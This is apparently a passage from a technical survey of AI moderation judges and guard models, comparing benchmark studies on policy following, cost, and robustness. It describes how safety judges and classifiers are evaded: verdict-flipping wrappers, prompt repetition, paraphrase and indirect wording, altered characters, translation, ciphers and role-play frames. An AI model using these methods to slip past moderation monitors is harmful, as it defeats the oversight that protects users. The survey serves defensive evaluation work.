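| Gemma 4 (26B), no moderation fine-tuning | 90.6 | 88.8 | 3.91 |
| AdaGuard (4B), no reasoning | 89.8 | 86.6 | 2.64 |
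| AdaGuard (4B), reasoning when needed | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.45 |

When AdaGuard could reason, it scored only 2.6 points lower on the held-out categories than on the others. This drop may have little to do with unfamiliarity, because the other judges also scored lower on the held-out categories, although Kazemi Rad and colleagues had not withheld anything from them. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, scored highest on the held-out categories.

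Much of AdaGuard's ability also came from its base model. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, the small Gemma model they started from had an F1 of 74.8 before moderation training and 80.1 after. The same training raised a different 4-billion-parameter model from 26.8 to 64.5, still well below Gemma's score before training.

These averages combine easy and hard cases. AdaGuard's F1 was 90.0 on easy pairs of request and policy but 63.5 on hard ones. Kazemi Rad and colleagues rated each pair's difficulty by how well three other models agreed on the verdict. The held-out requests also came from public datasets and went through the same process as the training data, so they may resemble it more than requests involving a new harm would.

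SafePyramid tests in more detail whether judges can follow unfamiliar rules, though on whole conversations instead of single requests. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules and expresses similar requirements through an invented framework with its own concepts and terms. A judge succeeds only if it names exactly the rules the conversation violates, usually five to seven. The table gives the percentage of successes.

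| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These scores understate how well the judges apply individual rules, because a single mistake among 33 rules counts as a failure. GPT-5.5's other results imply that it misjudged about 4% of the rules in the first and second policies and 6–9% in the third, so most of its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% probably reflects the larger number of rules. The invented framework made individual rules harder to apply, which suggests that judges rely partly on familiar ideas of harm even when given a policy. But the conversations were the same at all three levels, so the test measures how judges handle new rules, not new harms.

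The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had the most trouble with the length and structure of the policy. It did much better when Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, with any related exceptions. An operator could split a long policy this way, but would then have to run the judge many times per request.

OpenAI found a similar difficulty in an internal test that counts a verdict as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

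Guard models with learned categories are less predictable on new policies. Kazemi Rad and colleagues list Qwen3Guard among models that accept a policy at run time, whereas *RePolicy* (2026) groups it with models that use predefined categories. Pham and colleagues tested it and other models on two benchmarks of custom policies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 70.4 and 8.0, Llama Guard 3 had 13.2 and 59.5, and GPT-5.2 had 76.9 and 81.8. Neither benchmark consists of single requests, and the first includes rules unrelated to harm, such as a ban on emojis. Still, a guard model that does well on one custom policy may fail on another.

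### Errors in reading requests

A harmless-looking frame can mislead a judge because most policies allow for legitimate purposes. If someone asks for the toll message as training material for bank staff, a policy that permits education gives the judge a reason to allow the request, and the judge can't check whether the stated purpose is real. This may partly explain Qwen3Guard-8B's low accuracy on Young's professionally framed prompts.

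The opposite error is to treat sensitive words as evidence of harm. In Mozilla.ai's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron model flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench. These prompts sound dangerous, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. The same model's F1 scores on four standard benchmarks, which ranged from 82 to 89, did not reveal this weakness.

Stronger models make a related mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes matched keywords in a conversation without checking who made a statement or whether it was negated. For example, it could treat a chatbot's mention of someone else's view as an endorsement. A judge with this weakness might flag a person who pastes in a toll message to ask whether it is genuine.

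Other errors come from the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) acknowledges that its judge's policy does not cover everything, and that incomplete or ambiguous policies can still cause errors. A rule against impersonating relatives wouldn't cover the toll message. A rule against all deceptive messages would, but it would also cover an invitation to a surprise party. The policy's author can add exceptions, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, judges often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply.

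Finally, the text being judged can contain instructions to the judge, such as an order to return a particular verdict, and a language model may follow them. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give the system message priority over the user's text. A matcher doesn't have this problem, because its encoder only converts text into numbers.

That training is only partly effective. In one test, OpenAI checked whether user messages could make the model say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The 120-billion-parameter version resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20-billion-parameter version 51.2%, both lower rates than those of the gpt-oss models OpenAI built them from. But the test used the models as chatbots, so it shows that they can follow such messages, not how often this would change a moderation verdict.

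### Changing the style of a reply

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether the tone of a text can change a judge's verdict when its content stays the same. They studied only judges of replies. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of jailbreak results and added a fixed passage, which they call a wrapper, before or after each one. Six wrappers were meant to make harmful replies sound safe, and three to make refusals sound dangerous. The reply itself stayed identical, so a changed verdict was an error.

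The table shows results for seven of the eight judges and the two most effective wrappers for harmful replies. One wrapper is a short refusal followed by a hypothetical framing, and the other is a claim that the material is for a university course. The percentages are flip rates, the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe". The last column shows how often a judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

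| Judge | Refusal first | University course | Identical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

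Most judges hardly changed their verdicts. The two vulnerable ones had different weaknesses, so a judge that resists one wrapper may still be vulnerable to another. Repeating the query didn't help much. With a majority vote over three runs, the refusal wrapper still changed 18.2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and the university wrapper changed 11.9% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts in all three runs.

Better instructions helped far more. Under the general instructions, GPT-4o-mini already had to judge content and treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. With a shorter set, it had to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, and its flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. An operator may be able to fix a weakness like this without changing the model.

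The two wrappers in the table add a claim as well as a tone, so they arguably change more than style. Zhou and colleagues also tried passages that added only commentary, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. These changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Two people also reviewed a sample of 100 changed verdicts and found that the judge was wrong in 90 and the original label was wrong in the other 10.

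These flip rates don't apply to requests. A disclaimer at the start of a reply doesn't make the harmful instructions after it any less usable. But in a request, a claim about a university course can change what the user appears to want, and sometimes it should change the verdict. The study also used small or mid-sized chat models, so it doesn't show how the strongest general models would perform.

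### Repeating a request

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overflip*, tested requests, but on small classifiers that read no policy. They repeated each of 100 short malicious prompts many times within a single input to see whether the classifier would change its label from malicious to benign. Five of the nine classifiers changed their label, on 92%, 87%, 39%, 15% and 8% of the prompts, at average lengths of about 2,600 to 9,400 tokens, while the other four never did.

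The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, has the highest rate. That figure is uncertain, because in a second test of the same classifier, repetition changed the label for 71 of 92 prompts. Adding harmless sentences changed the label for all 92 but also made the prompts harder to understand. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted both the original and the altered version for 41 of the 71 repeated prompts, compared with 28 of the 92 padded ones.

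He and colleagues attribute the effect to how many small classifiers handle long inputs. Developers train them mostly on texts of up to 512 tokens, and beyond that length the classifiers distinguish positions only coarsely. Repetition also draws the classifier's attention to recurring structural tokens and away from the malicious ones. But He and colleagues inferred how the classifiers encode position from the classifiers' behaviour, and one of the three classifiers they call most susceptible changed its label on only 8% of prompts. Cutting inputs off at 512 tokens would stop simple repetition, but an attacker could then put the malicious text after the cut.

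It isn't clear whether LLM judges are also vulnerable to repetition. Two of the nine classifiers use small Qwen language models, and only one of them was vulnerable. Judges trained on long inputs may do better, but an operator would need to test this with long requests.

### Time and cost

Running a judge takes more computation than matching, because a model with billions of parameters processes the policy as well as the request. Written reasoning adds to this, since the model produces it one token at a time. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests on four A100 processors, Llama Guard 3 wrote about 3 tokens and took 0.83 seconds per request, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high reasoning effort wrote about 1,600 tokens and took 63 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues' matcher averaged 89 milliseconds on a single, much less powerful processor.

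More reasoning does not always improve the verdict. High reasoning effort lowered gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's F1 on the held-out categories from 86.7 to 77.7. Extra effort helped GPT-5.5 little on SafePyramid's independent rules but raised its score for nearly or fully correct answers by 14.5 points on the invented frameworks. These results support AdaGuard's selective reasoning, which cut its average time from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds without lowering its F1.

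Judges that replace written reasoning with internal computation are much faster. *RealGuard* (2026) reports verdicts in 27 to 57 milliseconds, depending on model size, which is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than a comparable judge that writes out its reasoning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports a judge about 11 times faster than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, with an average accuracy of 84.5% on policies supplied at run time. At these speeds a judge could check live chat, but its operator cannot read the full reasoning behind a verdict.

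Prices vary even more than speeds. Zentropi lists hosted prices of $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.4, $0.18 for Llama Guard 4 and $0.01 for CoPE-B-S1 after a free allowance. Checking a million requests of 100 tokens each against a 2,000-token policy would require the judge to process 2.1 billion tokens. That would cost about $5,250 with GPT-5.4 and $21 with CoPE-B-S1, before any charge for written output. Because the policy accounts for about 95% of those tokens, Zentropi's software processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result for later requests.

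OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To avoid delaying users, it sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation and intervenes if the verdict is unsafe.

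## Reworded and disguised versions of known requests

A user whose harmful request is blocked can reword it, misspell it, translate it, encode it or put it in a fictional frame without changing its purpose. Retrieval-based moderation misses the new version if its embedding is too far from those of the stored examples. An LLM judge fails if it can't interpret the new version, or if the new form makes the request seem harmless.

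### Synonyms and paraphrases

Replacing a word with a synonym usually moves an embedding only a little. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.83 between sentences that differ by a synonym, such as "He was happy" and "He was glad", measured with a small, widely used encoder. The average was 0.78 after a one-character typo, although a reader would barely notice the change. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) similarly found that typos moved the embeddings of questions further than LLM-written rewordings did. The encoder probably splits a misspelled word into pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data. In a longer request, one typo or synonym should matter less.

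Embeddings are less reliable when they have to rank a change of wording against a change of meaning. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared long documents with a lightly altered copy (with typos or synonyms, for example), a summary, and a copy with a changed meaning. A good measure should place the lightly altered copy closest to the original and the copy with the changed meaning furthest away. The best of five commercial encoders ranked all three correctly for 32% of documents and the worst for 1%, while counting character edits did so for 33%. Given encoders' trouble with negation, the copy with the changed meaning may have stayed closer than the summary, so these results don't show that typos moved the embeddings too far.

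Judges can also change their verdicts when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on paraphrased replies, not requests. Among replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36–75% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Among confidently safe replies, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase rated unsafe. The 36–75% range is imprecise because the guards seem to have rated few replies as confidently unsafe; several of the figures are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. The range also overstates how often a single paraphrase is rated safe, because a reply counts if any one of its paraphrases is.

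Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score. Using the average score as the target made the guards more lenient, so they used a stricter target when a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest. The training reduced how often paraphrasing changed a verdict by 45–81% on average, depending on the guard, and slightly raised accuracy on a separate benchmark for five of the six guards.

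### Indirect wording

A paraphrase can also make a request's purpose less explicit. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested this by producing three versions of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks: an indirect one that implied the aim, a direct one that stated it, and a blunt one with no softening. Two LLM judges and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each guard model's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat requests. Karne also sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, the model the guards were meant to protect, and counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once.

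| Guard model | Indirect, flagged | Direct, flagged | Blunt, flagged | Indirect and answered by Gemma, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |

Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones, so the guards were weakest on the version it answered more often. Three of the four guards did clearly worse still on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. gpt-oss-safeguard, the only reasoning judge of the four, was the least dependent on blunt wording, but it also caught the fewest blunt requests.

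An indirect request might be a milder one that deserves an answer. Karne checked this by grading Gemma's answers against the original requests. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were softened. For 297 of these, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful. This shows that the answers were dangerous, but not how a guard should respond, since someone with an honest reason might send the same indirect request.

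Karne also found evidence that a guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. He measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) differ between indirect and blunt versions of a request. He then added the average difference to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. This raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference computed only from harmless requests worked nearly as well.

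When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of each harmful request, its recall on requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. Training without the extra versions raised it to 42%. The guard trained on all three versions also flagged more harmless text. Adding the same three versions of harmless requests reduced that problem and left recall at 89%. Training on harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common remedy for false positives, made the guard disregard indirect phrasing and removed its gains on other benchmarks.

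Some monitors read the protected model's activations instead of the text alone, in the hope that the activations reveal harm even when the model complies. Three such monitors in Karne's test caught only 21–24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this idea on 15 models with reworded, persuasively framed and jailbreak-style requests. Simple classifiers that read the activations at the end of the request did about as well as classifiers trained on ordinary text embeddings, and caught fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused. Classifiers that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals at the same false positive rate, but this signal mostly followed the model's own decision to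 refuse.

### Altered characters

Ahmed and colleagues' embedding classifier still detected harmful requests when meaningless characters were added to them. But changing the characters inside words may prevent the encoder from recognizing those words.

Judges vary widely in how well they handle reworded and disguised requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 15 guard models on Russian requests before and after eight kinds of alteration, which included random capitals, inserted or replaced symbols, Latin letters, the wrong keyboard layout and an informal rewrite. The table shows results for seven of the models.

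| Guard model | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
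| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations. The other three, the Llama Guard models, missed fewer but flagged more harmless requests. They may have flagged strange-looking text regardless of its content, which would raise recall without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Part of the rise in false positives is simply because the original test set includes thousands of harmless requests that have no altered version, and these seem to be easier to classify. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of all the original harmless requests, but 5.3% of the 450 that Oblakov and colleagues later altered.

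Oblakov and colleagues also give results for each alteration for their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Typing on the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false positives, at 26.2%. The guard missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten informally, the highest rate for any alteration, compared with 4.1% of the originals and 13.6% of those with random capitals. The comparison is uneven because the guard had trained on five of the eight alterations, but not on the informal rewrite. Still, ordinary rewording can be harder for a guard than garbled text that it has trained on.

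Such training can be narrow. An earlier build of the same guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed on the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data included this trick but replaced a few letters differently from the test data. After Oblakov and colleagues corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the altered training examples, the guard missed 12.5%. Later changes repeatedly raised both recall on altered text and false positives, or lowered both.

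### Translation and codes

Translation only modestly weakened Alanova and colleagues' multilingual matcher. How well a judge reads a request depends on the languages in its training data. On a benchmark of toxic requests, Oblakov and colleagues report that WildGuard's F1 was 94.5 in English and 64.5 in Russian. Qwen3Guard's smallest model scored 91.2 and 86.3, and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.8 and 48.0, so translation into Russian seriously weakened only WildGuard.

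Codes cause more trouble for embeddings, because a coded text shares no recognizable words with the original. The encoder still produces a vector, but the vector mostly reflects that the text looks encoded. Decoding the text first, as Ahmed and colleagues' system does, works only for codes that the operator has anticipated. A capable judge may be able to decode an unfamiliar code itself, but a small guard model often can't.

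### Role-play and professional frames

Like other added material, a fictional or professional frame can move a request's embedding away from the harmful examples and towards harmless stories or workplace questions. Ahmed and colleagues' system checks for phrases that often introduce such frames, such as a claim to be a researcher, and can apply a lower threshold when it finds them. Real researchers and teachers use the same phrases, so the lower threshold is likely to produce false positives.

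A frame can also make a request easier to match. If the library contains many role-play attacks, a new role-play request may fall close to them because it shares their frame. This helps when the new request is harmful, but it can also cause harmless role-play to be flagged.

A judge can also make either mistake. Ming and colleagues' guard model flagged too much harmless role-play, whereas the most accurate guard in Young's tests allowed too many harmful requests with a professional frame. Guards may learn these biases because role-play is common in collections of jailbreaks and professional language is common in harmless training data. Neither frame shows what the user wants, so to classify these requests correctly, the judge has to disregard the frame and work out what the answer would be useful for.

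### Matching the disguise itself

Attackers reuse the same disguises for many different harms, so a matcher can also check for the disguises. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents EDDF (Essence-Driven Defense Framework), which compares the strategies behind requests instead of the requests themselves.

EDDF builds its library by having an LLM read each known attack prompt, list its techniques and combine them into a summary of up to 150 characters. If an attack tells the model to play an amoral character, for example, the summary mentions the character and the instruction to ignore ethics but leaves out the harmful task. An LLM then checks that the summary fits the prompt and contains no specific harmful details. EDDF embeds the approved summaries and stores them with the original prompts.

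When a request arrives, an LLM summarizes its strategy in the same way. For example, it describes "How can I kill a Python process?" as a plain technical question. EDDF compares the request's summary with the stored ones and retrieves up to five with a cosine similarity above 0.5. It then gives an LLM judge the request, its summary and the matching attacks. The judge has to work out what the user is really asking, decoding the text if necessary, and decide whether that would be harmful. It is instructed not to treat a request as harmful only because it shares a strategy with an attack. If no stored summary is similar enough, EDDF classifies the request directly.

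Xiang and colleagues tested EDDF with Qwen-Plus as the protected model. They first used the attacks from which they had built the library, which came from online collections and human red-teamers. They then rewrote these attacks with eight published methods, including nested fictional scenes, ciphers, translation, code-completion tasks and reversed text. The harmless test set combined questions that merely sound dangerous with ordinary instructions disguised in similar ways.

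| Defence | ASR, original attacks | ASR, rewritten attacks | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.82% | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Model analyses the user's intention first | 12.58% | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 16.37% | 36.59% | 12.46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.00% | 42.40% | 8.30% |
| Embedding classifier | 36.40% | 44.69% | 12.27% |
| Defensive text added to the prompt | 9.93% | 60.51% | 19.75% |
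| Text-pattern rules | 46.03% | 65.15% | 8.71% |
| Guard model with a few example attacks | 71.47% | 80.26% | 1.90% |

The last four defences come from Rapid Response, an earlier set of methods for adapting to new attacks from a few examples. Rewriting the attacks weakened all four, as well as the two defences that rely on the protected model's own caution. The defensive text was the second-best defence against the original attacks but stopped fewer than half of the rewritten ones. The embedding classifier lost only about eight points, but it had already let more than a third of the original attacks succeed. The guard model with example attacks had the fewest false positives because it flagged very little.

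Rewriting the attacks lowered their ASR against Llama Guard 3 by more than 12 points. This doesn't fit Xiang and colleagues' explanation that existing defences fail because they rely on surface patterns. At least 80% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against the weakest defence, so Qwen-Plus could still understand most of them. A failure to understand them therefore probably isn't the main reason the ASR fell. Llama Guard 3 probably flagged a larger share of them, perhaps because they looked strange, as in the Russian tests. The published results can't confirm this, because they don't give separate false positive rates for disguised and undisguised harmless requests.

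### What each part of EDDF contributes

Xiang and colleagues removed parts of EDDF to see which ones mattered. They ran these tests on the rewritten attacks.

| Version | ASR | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of summaries alone, no judge | 35.41% | 36.29% |
| Judge, matching raw requests with raw prompts | 21.55% | 22.07% |
| Judge, with summaries only in the library | 21.66% | 9.40% |
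| Judge, with summaries only of new requests | 15.24% | 10.80% |
| Full system | 5.71% | 2.18% |

Similarity alone did badly on both false positives and false negatives, even though it compared summaries of strategy. False positives were inevitable because a harmless story and a harmful request disguised as a story may use the same strategy. Combining the summaries with an LLM judge, which assesses what lies behind the disguise, brought both error rates below 6%.

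With a judge in place, replacing raw text with summaries on both sides also cut the ASR by about 16 points and false positives by about 20. Summarizing only one side helped less, probably because a short description of a strategy and a full attack prompt differ so much that their embeddings are hard to compare.

But none of these versions gives the judge a summary of the new request without retrieved examples. This comparison matters because the summary alone may lead the judge to check for disguises, and the judge's instructions already explain how to look past them. The tests therefore show that summaries improve retrieval or judgement within EDDF, but not how much the library adds.

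EDDF also depends on the strength of the LLM that runs it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR rose to 25.93% and false positives to 17.17%. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they were 24.67% and 12.73%. Both ASRs were more than four times that of the full system, and the Llama version's was slightly higher than that of the intention-analysis defence running on Qwen-Plus. Xiang and colleagues nonetheless describe the increases as slight and say that both versions still beat the baselines. A small model may miss the disguise when writing the summary and again when judging the request.

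### How far to trust the results

The main figures are probably too favourable, because Xiang and colleagues chose EDDF's settings using the same results they reported. Retrieving five examples gave an ASR of 5.71% and a false positive rate of 2.18%. Retrieving three gave 9.60% and 7.55%, and retrieving seven gave 9.10% and 10.21%. Changing the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 raised the ASR to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues say that a lower threshold reduces the ASR, but in their results 0.4 was worse than 0.5 on both measures. The results worsened on either side of the chosen settings, which suggests that chance played a part in the choice. The neighbouring settings, with an ASR of about 9–10% and false positives of about 5–10%, are a safer estimate of what an operator could expect. That would still be the lowest ASR on the rewritten attacks by a wide margin.

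The test was also easier than a test on new attacks would be. All the rewritten attacks started from prompts whose summaries were already in the library, so at least part of each attack's strategy was familiar. EDDF's instructions to the LLM also name several of the disguises in the test, including translation, encryption, Morse code and flipped words. An operator can reasonably list known disguises, but the results then measure resistance to those disguises in new combinations.

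Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that EDDF can't defend against attacks whose strategies are missing from its library, and they recommend updating the library as new strategies appear. The judge might catch some of these attacks anyway, but the study doesn't test this separately. A plainly worded request for a new kind of harm would be a different problem, since it might have no disguise for EDDF to match.

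Xiang and colleagues also tested EDDF against two automated attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt to find a version that works. On a small Vicuna model without a defence, the attacks succeeded 98% and 12% of the time, and with EDDF neither succeeded. This is encouraging, especially for the first attack, which still succeeded 46% of the time against the best alternative defence. But these attacks also started from prompts or requests in the researchers' own dataset.

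Finally, the ASR depends on how the study decides that an attack has succeeded. Xiang and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and asked GPT-4 to grade the replies. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions with the same grader, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation came from small changes in wording. This makes the exact level of an ASR uncertain, though it matters less when comparing defences scored by the same grader.

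### Whether the disguise still works on the protected model

A disguise that gets past moderation may still fail if the protected model can't understand the request or refuses it. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 370 harmful requests with no moderator in place. The models received each request in its original form and in four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

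No form was consistently the most dangerous. Only one of 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original showed a statistically significant increase in harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini giving them to 13.5% of the Chinese versions and 7.6% of the originals. Five other comparisons showed significant decreases. But different requests succeeded in different forms. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and a harmful one in at least one rewritten form. Neither of the two models tested switched from safe to harmful answers when the original was repeated five times, so random variation is unlikely to explain this.

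The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests. For 6–18% of 250 harmless questions, a model answered the original but refused at least one rewritten version. Ordinary users may therefore be refused because of how they word a harmless question, while an attacker who can try several forms benefits from the inconsistency on harmful requests.

These results seem to conflict with Karne's. Indirect wording made Gemma far more likely to comply in Karne's study, but here it reduced DeepSeek V3's harmful answers from 18.9% to 6.8%. The two studies used different models, and Karne gave Gemma eight chances to comply, while Zhou, Yao and colleagues gave each model one. The rewrites themselves may matter more than these differences. Zhou, Yao and colleagues found that only 82.4% of their indirect versions kept the original intent, and some had become abstract questions. Requests that no longer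 ask for anything dangerous should draw fewer harmful answers.

The risk from coded requests depends on whether the protected model can decode them. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used a code that replaces each letter with another. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini solved none of the coded test questions and gave no harmful answers to coded requests. After fine-tuning on coded text, it solved 88% of coded mathematics problems, but it also answered 74.3% of coded harmful requests, compared with 13.3% of the same requests in plain English. Some of the increase in harmful answers may come from the training data, which included coded harmful examples.

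Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern without fine-tuning. After learning the code from examples in its prompt, it gave harmful answers to 43.0% of coded requests and 2.3% of plain ones. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 12.0% and 0%. These experiments tested the protected models, not moderators, but they suggest a risk for services that use a small guard in front of a much stronger model. The stronger model may learn a code from the conversation and answer in it, while the code is unfamiliar to the guard.

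## Memorized examples and the limits of generalization

A similarity matcher works well only if past examples are a good guide to new requests. A classic theorem gives conditions under which they are, but a new kind of harm violates one of those conditions.

### What the nearest-neighbour theorem guarantees

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied the simplest kind of matcher, which gives each new item the label of its nearest stored example. They proved that as the number of examples grows without limit, this nearest-neighbour method's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error, the lowest rate that any method could reach from the same measurements. For a matcher, those measurements are the numbers in the embedding.

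Suppose that at some point in the embedding space a share η of requests is harmful. The best possible classifier always chooses the more common label there, so it is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). If the library is dense enough, the nearest entry lies at almost the same point and is also harmful with probability of about η. The matcher is wrong when the request and the entry have different labels, which happens with probability

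η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

This is never more than twice min(η, 1 − η). If 10% of requests at that point are harmful, the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the matcher 18%. Averaged over all requests, the matcher's error rate is at most 2*R*(1 − *R*), where *R* is the Bayes error. A Bayes error of 5% gives a limit of 9.5%.

Cover and Hart's proof needed some conditions on how the items were distributed. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the same result for every distribution, but still assumed that the stored examples and the new item are independent draws from the same distribution. For a moderation system, this means the library has to be a random sample of the traffic it will face.

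Suppose nobody was asking for toll scam messages while the operator collected the library. The nearest entry to a toll request stays some distance away, however many examples the operator adds from that period. That entry might be a grandson scam or a harmless question about how to pay a toll, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its label to be right. The matcher could be wrong about every toll request and still stay within the limit on the old traffic. Consulting more neighbours wouldn't help, because they would all come from the old traffic too.

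A harm can also be missing from the library just because it is rare. If it makes up one request in 100,000, a random sample of 14,000 requests has an 87% chance of containing none. Operators address this by deliberately collecting harmful examples, but then the library is no longer a random sample, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees little about rare harmful requests, because it bounds the error rate averaged over all requests. Suppose 0.05% of requests are harmful and the Bayes error is 0.03%. The theorem then bounds the matcher's error rate at about 0.06%, which is higher than the 0.05% error rate of a matcher that flags nothing.

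### Examples stored in weights

A matcher memorizes examples by design. If a test prompt is already in the library, the matcher finds that same prompt as the nearest entry and returns its stored label. The result doesn't measure how well the matcher handles new requests, but the operator can easily find and remove such copies before testing.

Training examples change a guard model's weights, and the model can overfit, which means it learns details of those examples that don't help with new ones. Memorization is an extreme case of overfitting. Outsiders without access to the training data can't check whether it includes a given test prompt.

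Neves and colleagues describe how much their detector, GuardNet, depended on its training examples. The first version did well on data similar to its training data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. After they added datasets with more languages and attack techniques, F1 on unseen data rose to 0.87 without changing the network's design. Training methods that discourage overfitting added only 0.05. Later they had to drop some datasets for licensing reasons, which lowered F1 by about 0.16, and longer training on the remaining data recovered just 0.02.

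These runs were exploratory and uncontrolled, and the data changed along the way. But they suggest that a gap in the training data can weaken a trained detector much as a missing entry weakens a matcher, or as a lack of relevant entries weakened Meta's Class-RAG.

### Accuracy on public and new prompts

Young's November 2025 study seems to show memorization in guard models directly. Of its 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Accuracy on the new prompts fell most for Qwen3Guard-8B, by 57.2 points, and least for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, by 6.5 points. Young considers the pattern consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, and possibly with contamination, meaning that the test prompts were in the training data.

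But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore be less accurate on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Recall on harmful prompts is a fairer comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals are enough to calculate it to within a few points.

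| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
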